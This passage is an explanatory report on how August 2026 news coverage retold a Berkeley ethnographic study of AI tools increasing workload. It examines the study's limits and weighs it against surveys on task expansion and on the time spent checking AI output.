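# AI tools, workload and burnout: the August 2026 reports and the research behind them

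## What was reported in August 2026

In August 2026, news outlets in Sweden, Israel, China, the United States and Ukraine reported that AI tools were giving workers more to do instead of freeing their time. Some also warned of burnout, the exhaustion and detachment that can follow prolonged stress at work. The tools were mostly generative AI, meaning chatbots, coding assistants and similar programs that produce text, code or designs on request.

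Technology companies had promised that AI would give people more free time. Andersen (2026) recalled in *AI skulle ge mer fritid*, published on the Swedish business site Realtid, that an engineering director at Google once predicted AI would bring a four-day working week by 2025. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, encouraged employers to try four-day weeks without cutting pay.

Most of the August coverage draws on two pieces of work. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the Haas School of Business at the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months studying how staff at one US technology company used AI. The BBC interviewed current and former employees of four companies that build AI. Several outlets conflated the two, although the Berkeley study is about people who use AI tools in ordinary jobs, while most of the people the BBC interviewed were developing AI under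 heavy competitive pressure.

### The stories and their sources

On 1 August, the Swedish business site Dagens PS published *AI skulle spara tid* ("AI was supposed to save time"), in which Jacobs (2026) reported a faster pace of work, more tasks and a growing risk of burnout. Designers had started to write code, and researchers had taken on technical jobs outside their training. People used AI in meetings and during breaks that had once given them some rest, and kept several processes running at once.

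Jacobs took most of this from an article by Ranganathan and Ye in *Harvard Business Review*, a management magazine, and cited the Norwegian online paper Nettavisen, which had also covered the study. The rest of the piece drew on two personal accounts and an expert opinion. Ky Decker, an American software developer, had described resigning under rising productivity demands linked to AI. Anine Aarvold Harto, a Norwegian systems developer, had told the business daily Dagens Næringsliv that when a two-day task shrinks to two hours, her employer expects her to produce more in the time saved. Researchers at the Norwegian School of Economics had warned that companies look at the productivity gains and underestimate the stress. These sources point the same way as the study, but only the study involved systematic observation of people at work.

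The second wave began on 10 August, when the BBC published its interviews. According to TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026), current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google described long hours, weekend shifts and constant deadlines, including some stretches at OpenAI and Anthropic when people worked more than 90 hours a week for weeks.

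Other outlets picked up the interviews within hours. The Chinese portal ifeng carried a summary by the technology site IT Home the same day, *科技领袖宣称AI将带来四天工作制，然而员工每周还要工作90小时* (凤凰网, 2026). The Israeli news site Srugim also published *'הרבה יותר עבודה מבעבר'* ("Much more work than before") that day, in which לוי (2026) reported working weeks of up to 90 hours alongside spreading layoffs in the technology industry and training that lags behind the new job market. The 90-hour figure very probably came from the BBC. Andersen's piece in Realtid and one on the American site Gizmodo followed on 11 August. In the Gizmodo piece, *If AI Helps People Work Less, Why Are AI Lab Employees Working*, Dellinger (2026) asked why the companies that sell AI as a way to save time do not seem to save time themselves.

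These stories relied largely on the same research. Judging by the summary on 凤凰网, the BBC cited the Berkeley study as background to its interviews, along with comments from Neil Thompson, who studies innovation at MIT. Andersen repeated both, and Dellinger linked directly to the *Harvard Business Review* article. That article, which was behind the Dagens PS story on 1 August, was therefore also the main research behind the stories of 10 and 11 August. The BBC interviews added new information, but only about a handful of unusual employers. Dellinger granted that the race between AI companies almost certainly explains part of the long hours at these companies.

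### What changed in the retelling

The reports mostly got the outline of the study right. Counts, who interviewed Ye for Berkeley, described three main ways in which work had intensified at the company: people took on tasks that would once have belonged to someone else, began working during breaks, and did more things at once. Jacobs gave Swedish readers the same three. The reports were less reliable on the details, some of which determine how far the study can be relied on.

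Jacobs presented "new research", but *AI Doesn't Reduce Work* (Ranganathan and Ye, 2026) had been published on 9 February, almost six months earlier. Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?* dates the fieldwork to April to December 2025, so the employees were using the AI tools of 2025. Nobody had gone back to the company to see whether the pattern held with later tools. Ranganathan and Ye also described the research as still in progress, but the August stories left this out.

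Some reports overstated how many people were studied. Jacobs wrote that the researchers had followed about 200 employees, which is the size of the whole company. Ye watched people at work, sat in on meetings and carried out more than 40 interviews, so she will have seen more of the staff than she interviewed, but Counts does not claim that she tracked all of them. By 10 August, the figure had grown to several hundred employees of one company in the summary on 凤凰网, and Andersen wrote of hundreds of tech workers. This matters more than an ordinary numerical error because "hundreds of workers tracked for eight months" sounds like a measurement of hours or output, but Ye's study was ethnographic. She spent time on site and asked people to describe how their work had changed.

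Jacobs wrote that the researchers warn of companies turning into "factories of burnout" if they bring in AI without adjusting the workload. The phrase is also in the Dagens PS headline, but it does not appear in Ranganathan and Ye's article. It may have come from one of the retellings between the magazine and the Swedish site. The researchers' language is more measured. In the interview with Counts, Ye talked about strain, reduced recovery and a pace that is hard to sustain, but did not use the word "burnout".

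The *Harvard Business Review* article does warn of burnout, and the early coverage kept its hedges. *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), published in the business magazine *Fortune* on 10 February, reported that nonstop work could lead to burnout and cognitive fatigue later on. A month later, Fortune (2026) dropped the hedge and described the same study as showing that AI tools could increase an employee's workload, "which subsequently led to more burnout". Jacobs's article contains both versions, with a growing risk in the text and, in the photo caption, AI leading to burnt-out employees, according to new research. This is the most serious of the changes, because a warning can rest on evidence that people work faster and rest less, together with what is already known about stress, while a result requires comparing burnout before and after, or between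 people who use AI and people who do not. Neither Berkeley's account of the study nor the early *Fortune* report describes any such comparison.

At least one retelling filled that gap with numbers. A March post on a personal website, *Berkeley Study Finds AI Increases Employee Workload Instead of Reducing It* (2026), listed among the study's key findings that 83% of employees reported a higher workload and that 62% of mid-level staff reported burnout, compared with 38% of managers. Counts gives no such figures. They would be odd results for a study based on observation and about 40 interviews, and they look like survey data from another source.

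According to the summary on 凤凰网, the Berkeley study found that a major reason for the extra work is the need to keep checking whether AI output is correct. Checking takes time, and other research has tried to measure how much, but it is not among the three main forms of intensification that Ye described to Counts.

Later reports repeated mistakes from Dellinger's article. It credits the research to Harvard Business School but links to Ranganathan and Ye's article, so Dellinger meant the Berkeley study and mistook the magazine's name for that of their employer. Dellinger also cited an "AI Work Institute" for the claim that workers spend about 6.5 hours a week maintaining their AI workflows and fixing mistakes. Two Ukrainian sites picked up the piece, first NV Techno and then InternetUA, which took it from NV Techno. By 13 August, InternetUA's *Навантаження лише зросло. Працівники ШІ-компаній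 працюють до 90 годин на тиждень* (2026) had repeated both names.

InternetUA had got the second detail right two months earlier. Its June article, *Замість полегшення — вигорання* (2026), reported on a survey of 6,000 full-time workers by the Work AI Institute, which belongs to the software company Glean, and gave the average as 6.4 hours. Neither error weakens the argument much, but a reader who searches for the Harvard study will not find it and might count it as a second piece of research beside the Berkeley one.

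The reports also disagreed about working hours. Dellinger wrote that OpenAI employees reported 50 to 60 hours a week as standard, and InternetUA copied that figure as the usual load at OpenAI. According to TechSpot and the summary on 凤凰网, however, a former OpenAI employee had worked at least 70 hours in most weeks there and now works 50 to 60 at another AI start-up. Two headlines overstated the hours instead. Andersen's headline has "tech people" working 90 hours a week, and the one on 凤凰网 is much the same, although the employees had given that figure for intense periods before a launch, known in the industry as sprints.

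### Workload, hours, intensity and burnout

Part of the confusion predates the news coverage. Ranganathan and Ye wrote that people at the company sped up, widened the range of what they did and let work spread over more of the day, and they used the single word "intensifies" for all three changes. The August stories then added burnout. Pace, scope, hours and burnout are different quantities, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another.

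*Workload* is the amount of work a person has to do in a given period. *Working hours* are the time a person spends working. *Work intensity* is the effort and number of demands in each hour of work. In the strict sense, *work intensification* is a rise in work intensity, but Ranganathan and Ye use the term more broadly to include wider duties and longer days.

Suppose a designer produces four page layouts in a 40-hour week. She starts using an AI tool, her manager asks for six, and she finishes them in the same 40 hours. Her workload has gone up by half, but her hours have not changed. Whether her work has become more intense depends on what the tool took over. If it does the tedious part of each layout, an hour may feel much as it did before. If she now has to direct the tool, correct its output and switch between two layouts, each hour takes more effort. She could truthfully tell an interviewer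 that AI has given her more work, even though her time sheet would still show 40 hours.

Headlines easily blur these distinctions. In November the Berkeley study was still circulating, now alongside an analysis by ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring computer activity at work. Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) reported that AI users were "working up to 90 minutes longer a day". ActivTrak had found a longer workday span among 9,140 office workers. This span is the time between a person's first and last recorded activity, including breaks. Someone who sends one prompt at nine in the evening adds hours to the span, though the extra work may take only two minutes.

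Burnout is a condition of the worker rather than a property of the work. The World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11) defines it as a syndrome resulting from chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed. Its three parts are exhaustion, mental distance from the job or cynicism about it, and reduced effectiveness at work. The WHO classifies it as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition. A heavy workload can contribute to burnout, but so can other things, and many people with heavy workloads don't burn out.

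The popular term "AI burnout" is much looser than the World Health Organization's definition of burnout. Jacobs used it for the whole development, from extra tasks to multitasking. Two weeks later, also in Dagens PS, the career coach Jansdotter (2026), in *AI-burnout*, used it for the mental tiredness that comes from using too many AI tools at work, or using them in the wrong way. Her definition might cover one tiring afternoon with a chatbot, but the World Health Organization's would not, because the stress has to be chronic and tiredness is only one of the three parts.

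## How the Berkeley study was done and what it can show

Aruna Ranganathan is an associate professor at Haas, and Xingqi Maggie Ye is a doctoral student there. As of early December 2026, they appear to have published only one account of the study, a magazine article for managers titled *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, which the American Association for Physician Leadership has reprinted. The article contains nearly as much advice as evidence and describes the methods in two sentences, but Ye explained more about them in her interview with Counts.

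### The company and the fieldwork

Ranganathan and Ye do not name the 200-person company. It paid for subscriptions to commercial AI tools but did not require anyone to use them, so it is unlikely that people did more because managers had ordered them to use AI. Employees may still have felt softer pressure, and Ranganathan and Ye describe expectations of speed rising as people saw how fast their colleagues now worked.

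From April to December 2025, the researchers observed people in person two days a week, roughly 70 days in all, and followed the company's internal communication channels. They interviewed staff from engineering, product, design, research and operations. On site, Ye watched how people structured their days and moved between tasks, and which tools they used for what. She also listened to how they talked about AI.

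Her interviews were semi-structured, so she had set topics but could follow up on whatever people raised. She told Counts that she asked people to walk her through their workflows and reflect on what had changed since AI arrived. Her topics included what they now attempted that they would not have before, how they divided their time and how they felt at the end of the day.

Ye and Ranganathan had no fixed hypothesis about whether AI reduces work or adds to it. They wanted to understand how AI was shaping everyday work, and Ye noticed a pattern in people's effort only as the fieldwork went on, so they probably did not go looking for overwork. However, they drew the idea that AI adds to work from the same observations they used as evidence for it, so it still needs to be tested on other people.

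The study found, as the August reports relayed, that people took on wider duties, worked during what had been breaks and kept more tasks going at once. Ranganathan and Ye think the process reinforces itself, because faster work raises expectations, and people then rely on AI more and attempt more.

### In the moment and in hindsight

Ye was most surprised that people described using AI from moment to moment so differently from their work as a whole. When they talked about prompting and experimenting, they described "momentum and a sense of expanded capability". When they considered their work overall, she told Counts, "a different tone sometimes emerged", and they spoke of feeling busier, more stretched or less able to disconnect. The economist Tim Harford (2026) wrote in *What if AI just makes us work harder?* that for these workers "the minutes are amazing but the hours are terrible", reversing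 a Douglas Adams joke about a job with good hours and lousy minutes.

If this contrast holds elsewhere, staff will answer differently depending on when their company asks. Someone who has just finished a task with an AI tool will probably rate the tool highly, but might say just as honestly at the end of the quarter that work has become harder to keep up with. Ranganathan and Ye add that leaders can easily overlook the extra load because people take it on voluntarily and often enjoy experimenting.

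It is unclear how many of the 40 or so interviewees felt more stretched. Ye said "sometimes", and in the article Ranganathan and Ye write of "many", "some" and "several" workers without giving numbers. Yet the article opens with the claim that AI tools "consistently intensified" work. That could be true even if few interviewees felt stretched, since someone's work can intensify without bothering them, but "consistently" is a strong word for a pattern that Ranganathan and Ye have not counted.

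The productivity gain is uncertain too, because Ranganathan and Ye refer to a surge but report no measure of output. Their evidence for it is what people said and what Ye saw them do. Gizmodo's *Researchers Studied Work Habits in a Heavily AI-Pilled Workplace. They Sound Hellish* raised the possibility that the sense of greater productivity was an illusion. If it was, the staff gave up rest without getting more done, and an employer would have much less reason to welcome their extra effort.

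### How far the evidence goes

Long observation is good for finding out how something happens. At this company, engineers ended up coaching colleagues who were writing code with AI and finishing those colleagues' half-complete work, often through Slack messages or quick conversations at someone's desk. Time sheets probably would not have recorded most of this, and an outsider writing a survey might not have thought to ask about it.

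Working out how much of the change AI caused is much harder, because it requires knowing what those months would have looked like without AI. Staff seem to have had the tools already when Ye arrived, so her picture of work before AI comes mainly from their memories. Ranganathan and Ye describe no similar company without AI and no comparison between heavy and light users within this one. Ye's questions may also have biased the answers slightly. Asking people what they now attempt but would not have before is likely to bring out examples of wider duties. She did not mention asking what work they had dropped, although the list of questions she gave Counts was incomplete.

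If the company had slowed its hiring in early 2025, for instance, its staff would have had to do the work of people it had not hired, and they might well have skipped breaks and juggled projects. They would then have been using AI partly to cope with a workload that was rising anyway. Ranganathan and Ye report that workers absorbed tasks that might once have justified hiring someone. They treat this as a result of AI, and it may be, but understaffing could also be part of the reason workers used AI more. Because the company is anonymous, outsiders cannot check whether it was growing, cutting costs or rushing out a product at the time.

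*We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), a much smaller study, also lacks a comparison group and is more explicit about this limit. It describes a 100-minute session in which twelve researchers worked on tasks with AI. Because no group worked without AI, the study could not separate the effects of AI from those of time pressure, unclear roles or immature workflows. It offers hypotheses rather than estimates of causes or of how common the problems are. Ranganathan and Ye got a far richer picture from eight months at one company, but they still had no comparison group. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* proposes following several organisations over time and comparing people who use AI alone, people who share AI tools and people who work without them. This design would also suit the Berkeley question.

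A study of one company also can't show how common the pattern is, and this company was probably more prone to it than most. Its staff worked on software, could choose their own tools and had colleagues nearby who could help when an experiment failed. A product manager there could start writing code on a whim. Gizmodo contrasted these workers with a hospital receptionist or a school administrator, who would be unlikely to want to do other people's jobs and build their own software.

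The evidence for longer days is thin, because Ranganathan and Ye report no log of hours. The engineer they quote on the subject was complaining that AI hadn't saved time, and said, "You just work the same amount or even more." That would be true even of someone whose hours had not changed. Ye was observing from the office and could not have watched people working in the evening. The times of messages in the internal channels might have shown how often people worked then, but the article gives no such figures.

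Ranganathan and Ye report no burnout questionnaire either. They mostly write that a growing workload "can in turn lead to" burnout, but in one later sentence they write, without the "can," that "the cumulative effect is fatigue, burnout" and a sense that work is harder to step away from. The passage is about risks, so they probably didn't mean that sentence as a finding, but a hurried reader could easily take it for one.

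In its summary of Ranganathan and Ye's article, published on 9 February, *Harvard Business Review* went further and said the study had found a surge in productivity "as well as cognitive fatigue, unsustainable hours, and other problems". Editors usually write such summaries, so the wording may not be Ranganathan and Ye's. Still, the summary presented the article's warnings as results on the day of publication, before the later news reports did so more visibly.

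### Evidence from other workplaces

No other study repeats the Berkeley one, but some research bears on how common the pattern is. *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), a preliminary study of software professionals, found that many participants said AI had added to their work, much of it checking and repairing what the tools produced. One participant said that bosses now assumed everything could be done faster: "they're giving me more work to do in less time". At the Berkeley company, people often took on more without being asked, so both studies support the idea of a heavier workload but differ on where it comes from. Some participants in the technostress study said AI had made their work easier. Ranganathan and Ye quote nobody who said this, though it would be surprising if there were no such person at a company of 200.

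Loujaina Abdelwahed, who heads economic research at the workforce data company Revelio Labs, studied a far larger group, using millions of reviews that US employees left on Glassdoor, a site for rating employers, between 2019 and 2025. Abdelwahed's abstract for Wharton's *Business & Generative AI Conference* reports that after the launch of ChatGPT, ratings fell by about 0.17 points more, on a five-point scale, at companies that adopted AI heavily than at companies that adopted little, after allowing for differences in the mix of jobs and in those jobs' exposure to AI. Among reviews that mentioned AI, workload concerns were the main driver of the negative ones, while the positive ones were mostly about learning skills.

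These results are preliminary and the difference is small. Heavy adopters probably include many technology companies, and many of those were laying off staff in the months after ChatGPT came out, which would also have lowered their ratings. Reviews also measure satisfaction rather than workload. But unhappy reviewers at many companies brought up workload without a researcher present, which makes it less likely that the Berkeley company was a complete exception.

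Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) gives some support to one detail of the Berkeley account, that existing staff absorbed work that might have gone to a new colleague. Nathan Wilmers, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory carried out 66 interviews at 58 companies for the study, and interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, which fits with that account. The study is broader than Ranganathan and Ye's but much less detailed, with little more than one interview per company. Its sample is also not neutral, because all the companies were customers of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

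Activity records come closer to showing cause. In *Why Hasn't AI Made Work Easier?*, the writer Cal Newport discusses the Berkeley research alongside an earlier ActivTrak analysis of 164,000 workers, which followed AI users for 180 days before and after they started using the tools. Their time in email, messaging and chat applications more than doubled. Their focused, uninterrupted work fell by 9%, but hardly changed among non-users.

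This design has a comparison group and data from before people started using AI, both of which the Berkeley study lacks. It is not an experiment, though, because people choose when to take up AI and may do so just as their jobs are getting busier. ActivTrak's later comparison of users and non-users is weaker on this point because, as Tech Times UK noted, people who already work longer days may be more likely to adopt AI.

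### Reactions to the study

No other researcher appears to have published a detailed critique of the study, and Ranganathan and Ye do not appear to have published a reply or a fuller paper. This is not very surprising, since they call the research in progress and a short magazine article gives other academics little to examine. In a later remark to *The Wall Street Journal*, which Newport quotes, Ranganathan only repeated that AI makes extra tasks feel easy and creates a sense of momentum.

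Most people who responded accepted the finding and discussed its consequences. Rebecca Silverstein, a clinical social worker, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that workers who fill every break with tasks lose time with colleagues as well as the chance to recharge. Her warning is sensible, but it applies only if people really are losing their breaks.

In *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, a blog post named after the article, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) recognised the pattern from his own work. He often works on two or three projects in parallel and gets a great deal done, but after an hour or two his mental energy for the day feels almost used up. He also knew people who were losing sleep because they could not resist "just one more prompt". Willison is a keen and experienced user, so his post is some evidence that the feeling exists outside one company among people who like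 these tools, but it is weak evidence about everyone else.

A developer who commented under Newport's post described a different experience. Tasks that used to take a week now took an hour, although juggling several AI agents added some stress. The work had become easier, but the developer's hours had stayed roughly the same because the employer expected them. This is one anonymous comment, but it deserves about as much weight as Willison's.

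Harford was more sceptical of the method, joking that some people consider ethnographic business research the worst kind of both business research and ethnography, though he admitted a soft spot for it. He thought the findings were familiar, because PowerPoint had led highly paid professionals to make their own slides, badly, and email had filled evenings with low-value messages. If he is right, the Berkeley pattern may have less to do with AI than with what happens whenever a task becomes easier to start. These precedents would make the study's findings more believable but less new. Harford overstated one point when he described the workers as "hurtling towards burnout".

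Economic theory does not settle whether a tool that speeds up work should lengthen or shorten hours. A freelance programmer who can now do ten hours' work in two might stop early, having earned enough, or might work longer because each hour pays more. The economist Alex Tabarrok expects people to work fewer hours in the long run, and in April he told Fortune (2026) that they would have to work out how to organise their lives around shorter hours. Ye's eight-month study of one company cannot refute that long-run forecast, because the employer still expected a full week from the people Ye observed.

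## Why workers take on more tasks

Ranganathan and Ye call it *task expansion* when product managers and designers write code or researchers do engineering work. The term also covers tasks that workers would otherwise have outsourced, put off or avoided.

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a report for OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, summarises the usual economic explanation for dividing work among specialists. Specialists are better at their own part of a job, but someone has to coordinate the parts. A designer who needed a little code used to find it easier to explain the request to an engineer and wait than to learn programming. A tool that writes code changes that comparison, probably most for small tasks, where explaining and waiting can take longer than the work.

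Under the same theory, AI can instead narrow a worker's job by taking over a task that separates easily from the rest of it.

### From a first try to a habit

At the Berkeley company, AI filled gaps in workers' knowledge and corrected them as they worked, so they depended less on colleagues. The workers described this as "just trying things". In Anthropic's (2025) study of its own engineers and researchers, one said that getting started with AI took so little energy that "I'm willing to tackle so many additional things". Another now took 80 to 90% of their questions to Claude, Anthropic's model, instead of to colleagues, although about half of those interviewed said teamwork had not changed.

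Trying a new task once adds little to anyone's workload, but the Berkeley researchers found that these experiments added up until people's jobs were noticeably broader. Ye told Counts that what had been extra effort could become "standard performance".

OpenAI followed about 6,200 workers from April to July 2026 to measure how often they repeated such tasks, according to *OpenAI最新研究：打工“牛马”用上AI 工作不知不觉变多了？* (2026), an account of the company's September report by the Chinese news agency 财联社. Tasks outside their occupation that they had already tried grew from 13.1% to 25.9% of their work with AI. Some of that growth is automatic, because the list of tasks a person has tried can only get longer.

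Workers who had used AI for a particular out-of-role task in one month had a 23.6% chance of using it for that task again the next month, compared with 8.4% for similar workers who had not. Earlier use therefore predicts later use, but about three-quarters of these tasks did not recur the following month. People who need to do a task regularly would also appear in both months, whether or not the first use led to the second. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) says only that jobs "could broaden even while their titles stay the same".

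### A designer builds a feature

Suppose a designer wants to add a filter to a search page. (The times in this example are invented.) Without AI, she spends two hours writing the request, waits three weeks, and then an engineer builds the filter in eight hours. With AI, she builds it herself in six hours and the engineer spends two hours reviewing her code.

The designer's workload has gone up by four hours and the engineer's has gone down by six. The firm gets its filter three weeks earlier and with two fewer hours of labour. Unless she drops something or gets faster elsewhere, the designer has to work longer or harder to fit in the extra four hours. The engineer may not notice the six hours saved, because the next request in the queue will probably fill them.

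If instead the filter was so unimportant that no engineer would ever have built it, and the designer would not have asked for it, she has six hours of new work and the engineer has two. The firm gains a feature that may or may not be worth those eight hours. The engineers at the Berkeley company who ended up reviewing colleagues' AI-assisted code were partly in this position.

The effect on hiring builds up from many small cases. If five designers each do four hours of engineering a week, together they cover half of an engineer's working week, and a firm about to hire an engineer might wait. The firm saves a salary while paying the designers the same as before. This can happen without any manager deciding to split an engineering job among the designers.

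Ranganathan and Ye report that staff absorbed work of this kind, but broader data show little effect on hiring so far. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) compared Danish workplaces before and after ChatGPT's launch and found that hiring changed no differently at those that encouraged chatbot use than at the others, though its data end in December 2024. In a survey reported by S&P Global, slightly more firms expected AI to reduce their staff over the coming year than expected it to increase their staff, with a net balance of -2 points.

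### How common task expansion is

Anthropic's study comes closest to addressing which version of the designer's story is more common. In August 2025 the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. This included documentation, testing, interactive dashboards and exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand. In a separate analysis of usage records, 8.6% of tasks in Claude Code, the company's coding tool, were fixes for minor annoyances that people say they would normally leave alone.

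The 27% figure is rough because the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, offered answers in bands of 20 percentage points, such as "0-20%" and "20-40%". Respondents used Claude in about 59% of their work. If the two averages can simply be multiplied, the new work would be roughly 16% of everything they did. Respondents also reported spending slightly less time on most types of task, so this does not mean they worked 16% more.

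Anthropic studied its own staff's use of its own product, and the answers were not anonymous. About half the respondents replied to a general post on internal channels, which probably attracted enthusiasts. Anthropic acknowledges these problems and doubts that the findings apply elsewhere. But the tools have improved much since August 2025, so the share of new work could be higher now.

The Danish study is much larger and more representative. Humlum and Vestergaard worked with Statistics Denmark to survey 25,000 workers in late 2024, in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including accounting, teaching and software development. Two research centres at the University of Chicago gave financial support. Where employers had done nothing to promote chatbots, about 8% of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of them, and about 5% were doing more of the same tasks. Where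 employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them or trained people to use them, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks. Even in those workplaces, recorded hours and pay had not changed.

Many of these tasks did not come from a colleague's job. About 42% of the new AI-related tasks involved generating content, 35% involved reviewing AI output or handling ethics and compliance, and about a quarter involved fitting AI into the workplace, such as by writing a usage policy. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, one in ten had new work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to how their students used it.

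OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) gives much higher figures for borrowed tasks. Of more than 800,000 work-related messages from US users, 16.8% concerned tasks associated with another occupation. Excluding generic activities such as writing emails raises the share to 43.5%. The full report, *Work at the Frontier*, gives a range of 28 to 77% across occupations. Axios' *Workers are crossing job boundaries with AI, OpenAI research shows* (2026) puts designers, customer service workers and HR staff near the top, at roughly three-quarters.

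These are shares of messages, though, and a message to ChatGPT is not necessarily extra work. A salesperson who asks for help with a spreadsheet may have been struggling with spreadsheets for years, and OpenAI has no comparable record from before ChatGPT. TechInformed explains that ChatGPT assigned each message to one activity in O\*NET, a US catalogue of occupations and their tasks. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, warn that measures based on chat logs tend to put too many chats into generic activities shared by many occupations. The 16.8% is safer to quote because OpenAI may have removed too many messages as generic before calculating the 43.5%.

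The survey that attracted the most attention in the trade press is also the hardest to interpret. *AI broadens work rather than reducing it, study finds* (Tilo, 2026), in the trade publication *Human Resources Director*, reported that 85% of knowledge workers were doing more of at least one type of work than a year earlier, while 35% were doing less of at least one. The survey company Toluna questioned more than 6,000 people in Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Poland and India, according to *Jabra study finds AI adds work & boosts collaboration* (Lagonsin, 2026). Jabra, which makes headsets and conferencing equipment, paid for the survey.

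The 85% includes increases from any cause, such as a promotion or a colleague's departure. Someone who moved just two hours a week from routine work to planning would count towards both the 85% and the 35%, even though their total workload hadn't changed.

Lagonsin's comparison of heavy AI users with light users and non-users is more informative about AI. Creative work had increased for 56% of heavy users and 30% of the rest, while administrative and coordination work had increased for 57% of heavy users and 38% of the rest. Some of the difference may come from seniority, because 30% of top managers were heavy users, compared with 8% of staff without management duties. Among frequent users, 64% said they collaborated more than they had a year earlier, compared with 25% of others. This doesn't fit well with the idea that AI lets people manage without their colleagues, unless much of that collaboration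 consists of getting help with half-finished work.

Other evidence points against task expansion. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) used the EU agency Eurofound's 2024 interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. It compared similar occupations in countries where more or fewer people had taken up AI, and found no clearly detectable effect on the tasks workers said they had gained or lost. Only 12% of the workers used generative AI, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect on them. Henseke also cites an experiment in which randomly chosen workers received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Office. They spent less time on email, but the number and mix of their tasks did not change.

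That experiment is the best evidence on cause and effect because the tool was assigned at random. It is less informative about the designer, since help with email doesn't enable anyone to write software. Coding tools can produce a working version of something the user could not have made alone, so task expansion is probably most common among people who, like the Berkeley company's staff, have such tools and the freedom to use them as they choose.

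### Chosen and imposed expansion

The designer who builds her own filter chose the extra work, while someone who inherits a laid-off colleague's reports did not, even if both use the same AI tool. One way to tell chosen work from imposed work is to ask whether the worker could go back to the old job description without anyone complaining. By that test, chosen work can become imposed within months. Once managers have seen the designer build three filters, they may plan on a fourth and expect other designers to build their own.

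Several surveys suggest that such expectations are widespread. Korn Ferry (2026), a consulting firm, surveyed more than 16,000 professionals in 11 markets. According to Human Resources Director's *Is AI making employees' workloads heavier?* (2026), 52% said AI tools had increased the number of tasks expected in their role, although 63% said AI made them more efficient. Korn Ferry's own press release instead says that the 52% had increased *workloads*, which is a slightly different claim. In the United Kingdom, Owl Labs (2026), which sells video-conferencing equipment, reported that 57% of employees said AI had increased how much they were expected to do in a day.

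Layoffs add duties more abruptly. In Korn Ferry's survey, 61% said they were doing the work of more than one role. The firm attributes this to AI taking over only part of a departing employee's work, which leaves the rest to the remaining staff. This is plausible. If a team of six loses two people and AI can do half of their work, the other four each take on an extra quarter of a job.

Korn Ferry has not shown that this is how most of the 61% came to have two roles. Companies also cut staff for ordinary reasons, and the survey covers managers who took over from other managers, with 42% of organisations having cut management roles in the past year. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* reports that Coinbase, Block, Pinterest and Shopify have all tied restructurings to AI. But in the same article Sophia Velastegui, a former chief AI officer at Microsoft,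 said that AI was becoming the convenient explanation for any staff cut. Where that is true, the remaining staff have more work because of the cuts, and AI at most helps them cope. Korn Ferry also has a commercial interest in finding that jobs need redesigning, because it advises companies on how to redesign them.

### Whether a broader job is a better one

Many people welcome the wider scope because it can mean new skills, less waiting for other people and more interesting work. Plenty of Anthropic's staff described it in those terms. One engineer said that building, meeting and revising, which used to take a couple of weeks, could now take a couple of hours. In a survey of 11,749 workers by the consultancy BCG (2026), 67% of regular AI users said that AI had improved their job satisfaction. Even allowing for people who dislike AI being less likely to become regular users, this suggests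 that task expansion isn't simply a burden. In the same survey, 41% of regular users reported more cognitive load, so some must have experienced both.

The claim that workers gain new skills is weaker. According to 财联社, OpenAI's researchers describe workers as borrowing expertise, because on tasks outside their role they tended to explain the situation and ask for a result rather than ask how to do the task. An engineer at Anthropic who had built a complex interface told impressed designers, "Claude did this - I just prompted it." Some of the engineer's colleagues worried that their existing skills were fading.

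In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) tested how well AI helps people do work outside their expertise, using an experiment at IG, a British financial technology company. According to Fortune (2026), the experiment compared web analysts, who regularly write articles for the company's site, with marketing specialists and with data scientists and software developers, who do not. Outsource Accelerator's *AI helps employees learn faster but hits an ‘expertise wall’* reports that there were 78 participants and that AI narrowed the gaps between the groups, but that people still relied heavily on knowledge of the field to produce expert-level results. If the same is true of code, the designer can build a convincing filter but will still need an engineer before customers use it.

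The added work is not always interesting. In the Jabra survey, administrative and coordination work had grown for 49% of people, and creative work for 50%. Two of the new tasks in Denmark, reviewing AI output and checking for AI-written homework, are unlikely to be what most people hope for from a broader job.

Autonomy depends on whether people can refuse extra tasks or at least charge for them, as freelancers sometimes can. Chin and colleagues found that AI-related projects on Upwork involved slightly more tasks than others, in more unusual combinations, and that clients offered fixed budgets about 52% higher than for other projects in the same category and month. Those are advertised budgets rather than payments, and the projects may have been harder in other ways. But a freelancer can see the longer list of tasks before agreeing a price, while a salaried employee usually takes on the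 tasks first and has to bring up pay afterwards.

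## The work of checking and correcting AI output

When the designer built her own search filter with AI, an engineer still had to spend two hours reviewing the code. This is *checking time*, the time people spend giving AI the context it lacks, verifying its output and repairing its mistakes. The person using the tool does some of this work, and whoever has to approve, fix or rely on the result does the rest.

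When AI speeds up writing, people have more to check, but they read no faster than before. Suppose an analyst used to write one report a week, which her manager read in an hour. With AI she writes three, so the manager either spends three hours reading or reads each report less carefully. The analyst can correctly report that AI saves her time, even if her manager now spends two more hours a week reading.

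Each report may also take longer to check. Typos and awkward sentences used to be signs of hasty work. *The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI removes these signs by making careless work look as polished as careful work.

### How much time checking takes

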